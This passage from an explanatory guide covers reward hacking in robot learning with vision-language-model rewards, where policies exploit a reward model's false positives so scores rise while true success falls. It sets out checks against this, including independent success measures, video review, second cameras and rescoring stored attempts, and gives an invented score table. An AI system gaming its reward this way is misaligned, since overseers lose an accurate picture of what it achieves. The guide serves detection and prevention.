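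SOLE-R1 can still be fooled. It scored a near miss as a success in the keyboard example from Memmel and colleagues. Schroeder and colleagues themselves warn that policies can exploit its errors in unfamiliar situations, and that a physical robot needs safety limits and monitoring that don't depend on the reward.

An imperfect reward does not always lead to visible hacking, as Baumli and colleagues' CLIP-trained agents showed, but the only way to find out is to measure true success separately.

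### Checks during training

The most important check is a measure of success that the policy is not trained on. In a simulator, this can be the true state. On a real robot, it can be a person's judgment or a sensor, such as a scale. A second VLM is a weaker choice because it may make the same mistakes as the first, especially if it sees the same images. If the independent measure later becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit it too, and developers need a new one.

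Someone should also watch videos of the attempts. The best ones to check for exploitation are those with the highest scores and those where the score and the independent measure disagree. The reviewer should also watch a few random attempts, because the highest-scoring ones won't show the successes that the model fails to recognise.

A second camera helps when a behaviour looks right from only one angle. The builder can use it in the reward, as the Stanford students did, or keep it for checking. If each camera wrongly shows a success in 5% of failed attempts and the errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces the rate to 0.25%. In practice the errors are rarely independent, since the gripper may hide the object from both cameras and the same VLM judges both views. Requiring agreement also leaves more real successes unrewarded.

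When these checks reveal a failure that the model rewards, the builder should add it to the reward model's training data or, if retraining isn't possible, to its prompt, as Tian and colleagues did. They also urge robot developers to save the failures from everyday testing. The model could instead estimate its own uncertainty so that doubtful scores can be ignored, but Tian and colleagues argue that it is very hard to estimate the false positive rate of a model that has seen only successes.

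After the builder corrects the reward model, the replay buffer may still contain the old rewards, so the program has to rescore or discard the stored attempts. The policy may also have to return to a checkpoint from before the exploitation began. The builder should then test the corrected reward model on earlier successes, in case it has become too strict.

Finally, training should stop when the reward keeps rising but success does not. Here is an invented example, with 20 test attempts at each check:

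| Practice episodes | Average model score | True successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 4 of 20 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 9 of 20 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 10 of 20 |
| 150 | 0.84 | 5 of 20 |

Judging by the model's scores alone, the policy seems to have improved throughout, but the true successes levelled off after 50 episodes and fell after 100. With only 20 attempts, the drop from 10 to 5 could be chance, so the builder should pause training, watch the videos and run more tests before deciding what went wrong. If the drop is real, the builder should keep the policy from episode 100, even though the model gives the last one a much higher score.
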